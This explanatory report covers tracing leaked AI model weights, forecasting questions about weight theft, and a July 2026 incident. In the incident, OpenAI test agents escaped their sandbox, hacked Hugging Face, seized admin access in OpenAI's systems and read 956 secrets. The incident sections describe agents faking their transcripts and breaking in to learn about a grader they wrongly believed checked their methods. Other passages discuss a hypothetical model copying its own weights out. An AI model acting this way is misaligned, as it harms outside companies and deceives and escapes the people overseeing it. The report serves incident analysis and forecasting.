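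Developers can make a model easier to identify by inserting a fingerprint before release, for instance by training it to give a particular odd reply to a secret prompt. If an unknown model gives the same reply to that prompt, it almost certainly derives from the marked one. This works only for models that the developer marked in advance.

A fingerprint that is the same in every copy identifies the model but not the customer who received it. *ZK-Trace* (2026) treats proving ownership, identifying the recipient and surviving changes to the model as separate capabilities, and notes that tracing a recipient requires an identifier that differs from copy to copy. A developer could, for example, slightly raise or lower certain weights in a different pattern for each customer. If a copy leaked, the developer could match its pattern to a customer.

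Customers can defeat a simple version of this by averaging their copies, which cancels the nudges wherever their patterns differ. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that embedding a different mark in each copy did not reliably expose recipients who had combined theirs. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes a scheme designed to withstand averaging, but the developer has to enlarge it as the number of customers grows.

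Mensch said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, but he did not say whether the watermark differed by customer or whether Mistral had used it to find the source. A user on his pull request asked whether quantising the model had removed the watermark. Another replied that Mistral had given its partners a quantised copy. If so, the uploader may have changed the file little or not at all.

### Retraining, quantising and merging

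People who obtain a model usually change it, often without trying to hide anything, and the evidence is mixed on whether fingerprints survive retraining. *SELF* (2025) found that a fingerprint calculated from the weights of Llama 2 7B remained recognisable even after fine-tuning heavy enough to damage the model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two other weight-based scores dropped clearly on some fine-tuned models. Inserted fingerprints mostly survived further training in the experiments of *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), but in the comparison by *EverTracer* (2025) some methods could no longer verify the model at all.

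Merging combines several models into one, most simply by averaging their weights. Bin Adil and Aamir use the fact that a sample of the merged weights is then the same average of the samples from its parents:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

Here y is the sample from the merged model, each x is the sample from one parent, and the α values are the proportions, which add up to 1. The proportions that fit best are the estimated recipe. On one merge with a published recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true values.

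This method cannot handle some merges of miqu. The page for *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes a 120-layer model made by stacking three overlapping stretches of miqu's 80 layers. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool rejects such models because their layers no longer line up with the parent's. A tester could still compare the layers one at a time, since each is a copy of one of miqu's.

| Test | After further training | After quantising | After merging |
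|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Comparison of weights | Usually works; some scores fall after heavy training | Works well in most tests | Can recover the proportions of an average; stacked layers need separate treatment |
| Comparison of answers | Weakens as the answers change | Usually works | Usually works, but may match several parents |
| Inserted fingerprint | Ranges from nearly intact to undetectable | Survived in the tests of *Prompt2Fingerprint* | Depends on the method |
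| Watermark that differs by recipient | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Averaging several recipients' copies can erase it |

According to Thakur and Khoury, a 2022 survey by Lukas and colleagues found no watermarking scheme that reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning (deleting the less important weights).

### Which copy leaked and who moved it

A provenance test can establish that an unknown model is Mistral's, and a watermark that differs by recipient may show which customer's copy it came from. Suppose Mistral had found such a watermark in the miqu files and traced it to one customer. An employee there might have uploaded the files, or an intruder might have taken them from the customer's servers. A software agent with access to those servers might even have copied them out without anyone directing it to. The weights and watermark would be identical in all three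 cases.

The public knows that a person leaked miqu because Mensch said so. He did not name the customer or publish any records. If a company found its model on an unknown server and suspected that the model had copied itself there, the tests described here could confirm only that the model was its own. To find out how the copy got there, the company would need custody evidence, such as logs of who or what had opened and moved the file.

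## Forecasting questions about stolen or leaked weights

In May 2022, ten months before LLaMA leaked, Metaculus opened two questions about OPT, an earlier 175-billion-parameter Meta model whose weights the company gave to researchers on request. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available …* (2022) asked whether a leak or hack would make the weights public before 2023. Metaculus' *Will Facebook decide to make the weights of the 175B parameter model …* (2022) asked whether the company would publish them itself. Because the questions were separate, forecasters did not have to guess which route the author meant. Both questions resolved No on 1 January 2023. The median forecast was 1% on each, from 57 forecasters on the leak and 68 on the official release.

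The forecasters got the outcome right, but a single No is weak evidence that 1% was the right probability, since a 10% forecast would also have implied a 90% chance of No. Two months after the questions closed, Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers in much the same way, and the weights leaked within about a week.

### Where the later forecasts stand

Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier …* asks whether any frontier laboratory (one that builds the most advanced models) will have its weights "stolen or leaked" before 1 January 2030. Six people had made a forecast by late December 2024, and seven by October 2025, when the question appeared on Metaculus' community page *Forecasting AI Futures*. The figures beside it on those dates ranged from 57% to 68%, but Metaculus labels them "Your forecast". They appear to be a visitor's own entries, including a guess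 at what the crowd would say, so quoting them as the community's forecast would be misleading.

The other three questions are on Manifold, a site where users bet play money and the market price serves as the probability. The person who creates a Manifold question writes its criteria and normally resolves it.

Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of …* asks about a cyberattack on one of four named companies before 2027, and stood at 41% on 9 May 2026. That looks high. An automated account that had bet on No pointed out that the market had run for two and a half years without a documented theft from any major laboratory. When an event has not happened during a period T, and a forecaster knows nothing else about how often it happens, one standard estimate of the chance that it will happen during the next period t is

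P = t / (T + t)

Here T is 2.5 years and t, from 9 May to the end of 2026, is about 0.65 years, so P is 0.65 / 3.15, or 21%. Two automated accounts that explained their bets gave similar figures, 18% and about 25%. Anyone who believed 41% must have thought that theft had become much more likely than in the previous two and a half years, or that companies were more willing to admit to it. Either is possible, but the market's probability may also reflect thin trading, as one bet of 78 units of play money had just moved it from 43.3% to 39.6%.

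The Manifold market *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a …* runs until 2030. On 16 December 2025 it stood at 50%, Manifold's default starting price, and only three people had traded on it, so the price is almost uninformative.

Manifold's *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?* concerned a Google DeepMind model that predicts protein structures. Google published the code in November 2024, but anyone who wanted the weights had to fill in a form and wait two or three working days for approval. The question's background text mentioned the LLaMA leak. On 10 January 2025, traders gave an 11% chance to a leak, 6% to an official release and 83% to neither.

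### Who must take the weights, and whose word counts

| Question | Who must take or release the weights | Whose word counts | If the facts are in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, before 2023 | Anyone, through "a leak or hack" | Metaculus administrators | Metaculus's general rules, including Ambiguous |
| Any frontier laboratory, before 2030 | Anyone who steals or leaks them | Metaculus administrators | The same rules |
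| Cyberattack on a named laboratory, before 2027 | Any attacker | Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic | The laboratory's stated belief is enough |
| Russian actor, before 2030 | A sophisticated actor with a Russian connection | A government, or private investigators and journalists who meet stricter conditions | A denial by the victim weighs heavily against Yes |
| AlphaFold 3, by 31 January 2025 | Anyone, through a channel that Google has not approved | Nobody in particular; two of four kinds of evidence must be present | Whichever came first, the leak or the official release, decides |

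The cyberattack question resolves Yes if one of the four companies discloses that it suffered a cyberattack after the market opened and that it believes the attacker stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. If the company never notices the theft, or notices and doesn't disclose it, the question resolves No. One of the automated accounts gave this as a reason for betting No, arguing that companies have every incentive to play down a breach or not disclose it. If a company announces a theft and later finds that it was mistaken, the criteria have still been met. A theft from a company outside the four, such as Elon Musk's xAI or Mistral, could not count.

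The Russian question has the most detailed criteria for avoiding disputes. The actor must have a Russian connection, such as belonging to an intelligence service or a known Russian hacking group, and authoritative sources must also describe it as sophisticated. The stolen model must have taken more than 10^26 FLOPs (arithmetic operations) to train, and its developer must earn more than $500 million a year. A partly trained model counts if its training was at least 70% complete. The thief doesn't have to run the model, but someone must confirm that the weights left the company.

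A public accusation by the US or British government, or by the victim's own government, is enough for a Yes. A cybersecurity firm must specifically report that the attackers took weights, and its report needs support from a major news outlet. Journalists working alone need several independent sources, technical details and statements on the record. If the victim denies the theft or the Russian role, the denial "weighs heavily" against Yes but does not rule it out. The resolver would therefore have to use judgment if a company worried about its reputation denied a theft that a government had announced.

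Even this text leaves some cases unclear. Insiders count if they act for Russian interests, but every actor must also be sophisticated. An employee who copies the weights onto a portable drive for a Russian agent hasn't done anything technically complicated, so the resolver would have to decide whether the intelligence service's sophistication is enough.

For AlphaFold 3, the author defined a leak by the channel. Any release that Google had not publicly approved would count, including a "controlled leak" that managers had quietly permitted. This is a good piece of drafting because a resolver does not have to find out what anybody inside Google intended. To verify a leak, the resolver needs two of the following:

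- benchmark results that match DeepMind's published ones
- protein predictions that match the model's known outputs
- an analysis by established researchers
- confirmation from Google, for instance in a demand that a website remove the files

The top two items on the list both measure what the model can do, so someone who trained a good enough imitation of AlphaFold 3 could satisfy both without having seen the weights. Miqu's answers and scores had left the same doubt about whether it was a leak or an imitation.

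### Three events put to the five texts

These question texts can give different results for the same event. In a LLaMA-type leak, an approved outsider posts the weights publicly. In a miqu-type leak, a customer's employee uploads them anonymously, and the developer later confirms that the model is its own.

The remaining event is a hypothetical self-exfiltration. A coding agent uses a security flaw to copy its own weights out of its developer's network, and the developer discovers the transfer in its logs and announces it. The answers below assume that the question covers this developer and model.

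| Question | LLaMA-type leak | Miqu-type leak | Self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT wording | Yes | Yes | Only if the public can download the copy |
| Any frontier laboratory | Yes | Yes | Probably Yes |
| Cyberattack on a named laboratory | No | No | Yes, if the company describes it as a cyberattack and a theft |
| Russian actor | No, unless the leaker acted for Russia | No, unless the leaker acted for Russia | No |
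| AlphaFold 3 wording | Yes | Yes | Only if the public can download the copy |

The assumption about size matters for the Russian question. A common approximation for the arithmetic needed to train a language model is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Meta trained the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 65 × 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^12 ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

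That is about 1/180 of the threshold, so the question would have resolved No for the LLaMA leak even if a Russian intelligence officer had posted the torrent.

Neither leak would satisfy the cyberattack question, because a person who passes on files they were allowed to hold has not attacked anyone. Even if an intruder had taken LLaMA's download link from an approved researcher's mailbox, a strict resolver would probably still say No, because the attack would have been on the researcher and the criterion requires an attack on the company.

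The cyberattack question is the most likely to count a self-exfiltration as a theft by accident. Its author required a cyberattack and stolen weights, but did not require a human to be responsible for either. A company could easily describe the hypothetical event in those words, since the agent exploited a security flaw and removed the company's property. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, news reports routinely called the episode an attack. But the company might equally announce that an agent had "exceeded its permissions", and the question would then probably resolve No.

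Traders on this market do not seem to have considered the possibility that a model might copy itself out. The automated accounts that explained their bets discussed state hackers, the companies' security and their reluctance to disclose. One listed what would change its estimate but did not include this possibility.

The "stolen or leaked" headline has a similar gap. "Stolen" suggests a thief, and a resolver might argue that a model cannot steal. But if the company no longer controls its weights and nobody gave permission, many readers would expect a Yes, because a No would imply that nothing of the kind had happened.

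The gap is harmless for OPT and AlphaFold 3, which could not leak their own weights. AlphaFold 3 takes a description of molecules and returns a predicted structure, so a person or another program would have to put its weights online. The gap becomes a problem when someone reuses the wording for a model that works as an agent. A question that counts any unapproved channel would then resolve Yes if the agent uploaded its own weights to a public website. Manifold's *When will the weights for Apple's on-device LLM be leaked?* has the same gap, since it resolves once people can download the weights, whoever posted them.

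The word "exfiltrated" can also hide the difference. In Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated …*, "exfiltrated AI" could mean either a model copied by a spy or a model that copies itself. The 2026 threshold is ambiguous too. It is written as "10e26", which in standard notation means 10 × 10^26, or 10^27, although many people write it when they mean 10^26. A stolen model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would exceed the lower figure but not the higher one.

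The Russian question clearly excludes the hypothetical event because its list of possible actors contains only people and organisations. A later Metaculus question, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July …*, is equally clear because it names AI agents. It is about whether the agents in the Hugging Face incident exfiltrated any OpenAI weights, though its headline doesn't specify who must confirm this. Its 14 forecasters put the chance at 7% on 9 September 2026.

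### The public record on theft

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Alper's Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA …* (in French translation), he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their models' weights, and for details of their defences. He argued that a hostile group with the weights of an advanced model could endanger all of humanity, and that a Chinese theft could erase the American lead at once. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

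Khanna's request suggests that even a member of Congress with a special interest in the subject lacked a reliable count. Alper wrote that few cases were known in which malicious actors had stolen weights, but named none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed case. These statements are close enough that they may differ only in what they count. RAND, for example, was describing leaks rather than thefts when it wrote in 2024 of at least one known case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly.

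Several things people call AI theft involve no weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, distilling American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models dated 20 November, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on "capabilities extracted from American models". A company can distil a model through an ordinary account, and it ends up with a different set of weights. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. That theft of secrets would not resolve any of the five questions Yes.

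### How well the companies could resist a theft

RAND's report grades a company's protection of its weights on a scale of five security levels, according to the strongest attacker it could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The routine operations of the most capable states |
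| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND also identified 38 distinct ways an attacker might obtain weights, from recruiting an employee to compromising a supplier. Manifold's Russian question cites the figure as background. The list helps a company plan its defences, but the count does little to help forecasters estimate how often thefts will succeed, because one neglected route may matter more than the other 37 together.

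The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources when it put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three, and Reuters could not independently verify its report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But some of the support for it is on the record. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had also admitted in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The company added that no leading developer had reached the level required.

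The admission about insiders deserves as much attention as the one about states, because people with permitted access apparently leaked both LLaMA and miqu.

Rosen said better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting what employees can access, all of which could slow the companies' research. Anne Neuberger, a former senior US cybersecurity official, thought the companies could do a lot more and the government should require it. Newsit reports that both companies replied to the Financial Times. Anthropic agreed that it needed to invest more in defending against advanced states, while OpenAI pointed to its many layers of protection, some of which use AI.

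A rating of this kind measures how hard a theft would be. Newmoney's Greek account of the *Financial Times* story rightly warns that the rating is not a finding that anybody has stolen anything. A poor rating suggests that theft is easier, but a company that cannot keep out a capable state may also not notice when that state copies its weights, and a theft that nobody detects leaves the cyberattack question at No. This problem affects the Russian question a little less, because a government could make the accusation based on its own intelligence.

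RAND's levels also concern people and institutions as attackers, so they do not translate directly into a probability of self-exfiltration. Dean's (2025) *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, uses an extended version of RAND's levels to forecast how well the leading projects would resist theft, and separately estimates whether an AI could gain full control of the servers it runs on. A company might do well against one risk and badly against the other. An agent inside the network starts with access that a foreign hacker would have to gain, but the company can withdraw its own agent's permissions, which it cannot do with a foreign hacker.

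### Why access to Claude Mythos was not weight theft

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had accessed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because it considered the model highly capable at hacking. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), they got in on the day Anthropic announced it would give the model to a limited number of companies.

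The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group belonged to a private Discord channel and used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They located the model online using information from an earlier data leak at Mercor, which supplies training data. The Next Web reports that they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They had used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and reportedly also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

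The group showed that it could send requests to the model and receive answers. The model was still running on somebody else's computers, and the company that controlled those computers or the contractor's account could end the group's access. Someone who had stolen the weights could keep using the model after the account was closed. Fortune (2026) reported on 23 April that the group still had access, but this does not show that nobody could cut it off. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the intrusion had spread beyond them.

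The episode does not meet the cyberattack question's criterion, because Anthropic has not announced that it believes anyone stole weights. It should not satisfy the "stolen or leaked" question either, but press wording could mislead a hurried resolver of that question. Fortune described the model as having "leaked", although its reporting was about logins, and the Metaculus headline uses the same word about weights.

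A resolver should also be careful about the claim that Anthropic explicitly said the weights were not stolen, which one of the automated accounts on Manifold gave as part of the reason for its bet. Anthropic's press statements covered how far the access had spread and did not mention weights, and Techopedia noted at the time that the company had not said whether anyone had removed data. The case for No is that there was no report that the group held the files, and that everything the group showed Bloomberg could be done with a login.

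## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Three months after outsiders used Claude Mythos without permission, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The agents had got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

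Nobody established whose agents they were until 20 July. It is unclear whether any of OpenAI's weights left the company in those weeks, because OpenAI's published accounts do not cover this.

### Matching the two investigations

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the company's description of the attacker as an "agentic security-research harness" (software that lets a language model carry out long chains of actions). The company added that the model was "still not known". Its staff had more than 17,000 logged events and, according to The Record, analysed them with an open-weight model on the company's own computers, because the safety filters of leading commercial models blocked the work. Fortune (2026) gave a later count of 17,600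 actions, most of which failed.

Hugging Face could not identify the model from these records. The provenance tests that would have suited miqu need either the model's weights or a service that answers questions, and Hugging Face had only a list of the attacker's actions. It also could not tell from the list whether a criminal was directing the agents.

On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI says it found evidence against its own agents only three days later, although it had already missed several signs. In late May an internal team had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same hacking test, and they decided not to stop it. In early July the agents' traffic crashed a shared server, which OpenAI rebuilt before restarting the tests on 7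 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) highlighted OpenAI's admission that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI wrote in a blog post published on the same day as the report that they "should have" done so.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts on an internal server. Agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI describes this activity as separate from the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, but the alert led it to discover that its agents were behind the break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, this alert would not have gone off, and OpenAI might have taken longer to suspect them.

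On 20 July the two companies compared notes and found three matches:

- OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the attack.
- The name of an internal OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So did the same outside account.

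The credentials are the weakest evidence of the three matches. The agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials on public web pages, where another attacker could have found them too, and OpenAI wrote only that this match made a connection "possible". The server name is better evidence, although attackers often route their traffic through other people's machines, as these agents also did. It would be a strange coincidence if an unrelated attacker had used the same outside account as well. The same day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

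Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts from the start of the attack on 11 July. By OpenAI's account, less than a day passed between the discovery and the call to Hugging Face, though the headline could suggest that OpenAI knew for ten days. No outside investigator has published a check of what the company knew and when.

The three matches tied the attack to OpenAI's test environment, but a person at OpenAI could in principle have directed it from there. The agents' transcripts, which record their reasoning, commands and results, are evidence against that. OpenAI showed about 1,300 of them to researchers from METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and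 Greenblatt, 2026) found that all or nearly all of the agents had started with ordinary tasks from the hacking test. Their instructions were to attack a specified practice target using only one intended weakness. Other agents, not people, then recruited them for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes actions that "no human directed".

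On 18 July, a resolver could not have determined whether an AI system had attacked a company on its own initiative. Hugging Face's records supported the claim that the attacker was an AI system, but only OpenAI held the records that could settle whether it had acted on its own initiative.

### Where the models ran

The agents acted far outside their bounds, but on the reported facts the models stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI runs each agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer separate from the machines that store the weights and run the model. An agent that escapes its sandbox can reach more systems with its commands, but escaping does not move the weights.

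The phrase "outside its developer's control" treats four separate facts as one. The first is whether a copy of the model got out, and no copy is known to have done so here. OpenAI operated the models throughout and paid for the computing they used, though the agents also ran commands on other companies' machines.

The way the attack ended suggests that the agents would not have kept running without OpenAI. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget. When Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, one agent found its access gone and recorded that it would wait. OpenAI began stopping the remaining test runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert, and had blocked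 new ones by the next day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI could therefore stop the agents, but it was slow to learn that it needed to. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, 11 days before the alert. Hugging Face could shut them out of its own systems but could not switch off the models. For a forecasting question about loss of control, the relevant facts are that OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for more than a week but kept the ability to stop them.

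Resolvers should be careful with the word "persistent" in accounts of the incident, because it can have two meanings other than autonomous persistence. Wijk and colleagues call the research model "highly-persistent", meaning that it keeps working at a task for a long time. OpenAI had trained it to do this, and found that its agents rarely gave up even on tasks that were probably impossible. Security staff also call an account or program persistent when it survives a restart.

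The other word is "exfiltrate". One agent asked the others to hold off while it prepared a "safe exfil", which OpenAI says referred to a dataset related to the test. A resolver who searched the published accounts for "exfiltrated" would find plenty of stolen data and source code, all belonging to Hugging Face or its users.

### Scripts and accounts left behind

The agents left behind a script on Hugging Face's servers that collected instructions, carried them out and sent back the results. In OpenAI's own systems, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, shut down six groups of programs the agents had started and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used to exchange messages. In a 28 July update to its original disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had got into four accounts on four outside services during the attack. They used one to relay traffic and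 hold material and another to store data, and they only read from the other two.

None of these is a running copy of the model. The script only carried out commands chosen by a model on OpenAI's computers. Once OpenAI stopped the agents, a surviving script would have kept checking for commands but received none. An account is just a database entry that lets its holder log in.

Material that agents leave behind can still help later agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store six days before, and used them to regain administrator access. This means of access had outlasted the agents that created it, but it would have gone unused if OpenAI had not started the new agents as part of another test run.

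This distinction matters for questions that ask whether an AI system was "still active" outside its developer's systems after a certain date. A security company might find one of the agents' scripts running on a server in August and report that the agent was "still active". The resolver would need to check whether the server was also running the model, which would take far more memory and computing power than the script.

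### What OpenAI has said about the weights

In its three published accounts (the disclosure of 21 July with its updates, and the report and blog post of 26 August), OpenAI does not say whether the agents reached or copied any weights. The company said the incident had not affected customer data or the function or availability of its products. It did not mention weights there, perhaps because the statement was meant to reassure customers. In July The Record noted that OpenAI had not said what data the agent had accessed or how long it had been inside. OpenAI covered both points in detail for Hugging Face in the August report, but still did not mention whether weights were at risk.

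The omission stands out because the report is specific about other dangers. OpenAI says that agents had replaced a trusted piece of software in a shared store with their own version, and that it found no evidence that any other test had run that version. It could have added a similar sentence about weights, but outside lawyers took part in the response, so the omission may reflect legal caution.

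OpenAI says that by 23 July it had locked down the weights of the research model and all related models, and staff had reported that all work using them had stopped. The 28 July update describes the research model as deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. On 29 July staff found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) still in light use and shut it down. OpenAI later moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

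This is weak evidence either way. A company that had seen its model attack somebody would want to stop its own staff and agents from using it, whether or not a copy had escaped. Replacing the keys makes most sense if somebody might have seen the old ones, but companies often replace keys after any intrusion. The checkpoint found on 29 July is more useful for judging how far to trust a later assurance that no copy exists elsewhere. It was inside OpenAI, so it had not escaped, but the company had overlooked it for six days after staff reported that everything had stopped. An inventory with gaps like that would be a poor basis for such an assurance.

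The events of 19 July matter most for judging whether the agents could have copied the weights. By then agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster that supported the company's sandboxes. OpenAI says they read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store in its cloud systems at 14:43 UTC. It does not say whether any of these secrets would have given access to its stored weights. Staff began stopping the runs 174 minutes later, which is long enough to move about 420 gigabytes at the speed at which the server in Chicago downloaded LLaMA. OpenAI has not published the size of the research model, so the time available does not rule out a copy, even if the agents could not have started before 14:43.

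A copy still seems unlikely, for several reasons. Everything published about the agents' reasoning concerns passing the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had asked the cloud service to simulate every destructive command rather than run it. At 17:34 on 19 July, three minutes before staff began shutting the runs down, one agent solved its assigned challenge in the intended way, which suggests that at least some agents were still working on the test. OpenAI also examined the outside account that the agents used most and reports that it contained credentials, attack code and responses from other services.

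The message board is also too small to have held the weights. Wijk and colleagues identified 1,048,169 file fragments on it, and the examples they print are roughly 200 characters long. At that length, the fragments would total about 210 megabytes. Even if all 20 million entries in that part of the server were as long, they would total about 4 gigabytes, while the largest miqu file is 48.8 gigabytes. However, the board could have carried a password or an address that led to the weights. The agents also moved at least one larger file by another route, a 731-megabyte download that OpenAI describes, but that file came into OpenAI's systems from outside.

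A copy of the weights therefore looks improbable, but that judgment relies heavily on inference. OpenAI could replace much of that inference with records of who or what opened the weight files between 8 and 20 July and how much data left its network.

### What METR and Redwood could check

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. On 29 July they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, covering the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company invited them back twice to look at more data. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free GPT-5.6 Sol use for the analysis. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They say nothing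 removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents already knew how to produce the answers the test required. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had produced those answers, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about that scorer. These findings are the best public evidence of what the agents were trying to do, and nothing in them suggests an attempt to copy a model. But the investigation had limits that matter a great deal for proving that no copy left.

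The agreed scope excluded the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's own investigation. The researchers had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request what they wanted. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. Even complete answers to the seven questions would not have shown whether anything had opened the weight files.

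The official period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the data came from 7 July or later. It excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, including the hours on 19 July when they read the secrets. But the researchers already had some evidence from that week. OpenAI had collected the message board on 20 July, and 694 of the 5,855 files that the researchers identified on it date from outside 7–13 July. Almost all of those must come from 14–19 July, because OpenAI had wiped the previous board on 6 July. An outside check of the period when a copy was most likely would have to start with those files.

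OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. It chose most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the main message board, and some others by looking for signs of the intrusion. An agent that had copied weights without using the board could easily be missing. To test their coverage, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their agents had produced well over 95% of the messages, and that their transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity on the board once they allowed for missing stretches. This coverage is good for studying how the agents worked together, but the figures do not measure what the agents did elsewhere.

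**Altered transcripts.** In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the researchers found were small experiments like this one. They looked for subtler alterations and found none, but could not rule them out. A transcript with no sign of copying is therefore slightly weaker evidence that no copying took place.

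There are two reasons not to make too much of this. Agents had to take visible steps to set up the deception, and they showed no interest in altering their recorded reasoning. An agent that planned to copy weights would probably have mentioned the plan there. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the graders and monitors use a different record, and OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy.

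**Analysis by AI agents.** Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read them and write summaries, which came to well over a thousand pages. The researchers checked samples by hand and sometimes took a while to notice mistakes. They note that GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. They found no instance of it lying to them but could not rule it out. For the question of the weights, carelessness is probably a bigger worry than lying. An attempt to copy a file could take up only a few lines of a transcript, and a summarizing agent looking for something else might leave it out.

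The researchers state most of these limits themselves and did not claim to have shown that the weights were safe. Misunderstanding is more likely to come from readers who hear that independent experts investigated the incident and assume they checked everything.

### The demand for proof

The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* argued that OpenAI should have to show that its AI had not left a copy running on somebody else's computer. The writer said this did not seem very likely, and that they had not raised it sooner partly for fear of sounding alarmist. But they thought people should make this demand every time an AI gets out of a sandbox, however unlikely they think a copy is, because other industries where failures can kill people have to demonstrate that they are safe. They wanted OpenAI to provide as much evidence as possible to convince independent experts, and objected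 that everyone was treating the incident as over.

A comment on the page argues that a large model needs so much specialised memory that anyone who owned enough of it would probably notice a stranger using it. This is a fair reason to doubt that a copy is secretly running on somebody's idle machines. The argument is weaker if someone has rented the machines, and it does not apply to a copy in storage, which needs no special hardware.

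The demand is reasonable and modest. OpenAI cannot prove that no copy exists anywhere, but it could publish what its logs show about access to the weight files, including any gaps, and let outsiders check the logs. OpenAI says that the security company CrowdStrike validated its key findings. If those findings included one about the weights, OpenAI could easily say so.

### The Metaculus question about the weights

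The Metaculus question with a 7% forecast in September 2026 asks whether it will "be confirmed before 2027" that the "swarm" exfiltrated "any OpenAI model weights". At that point, nearly four months before the deadline, it had only 14 forecasters and four comments, and nobody had added anything to its list of factors that might influence the forecast.

It would be a mistake to read the 7% as the chance that a copy left. Leaving aside false confirmations, the forecast combines two probabilities:

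P(Yes) = P(weights copied) × P(confirmed before 2027, if copied)

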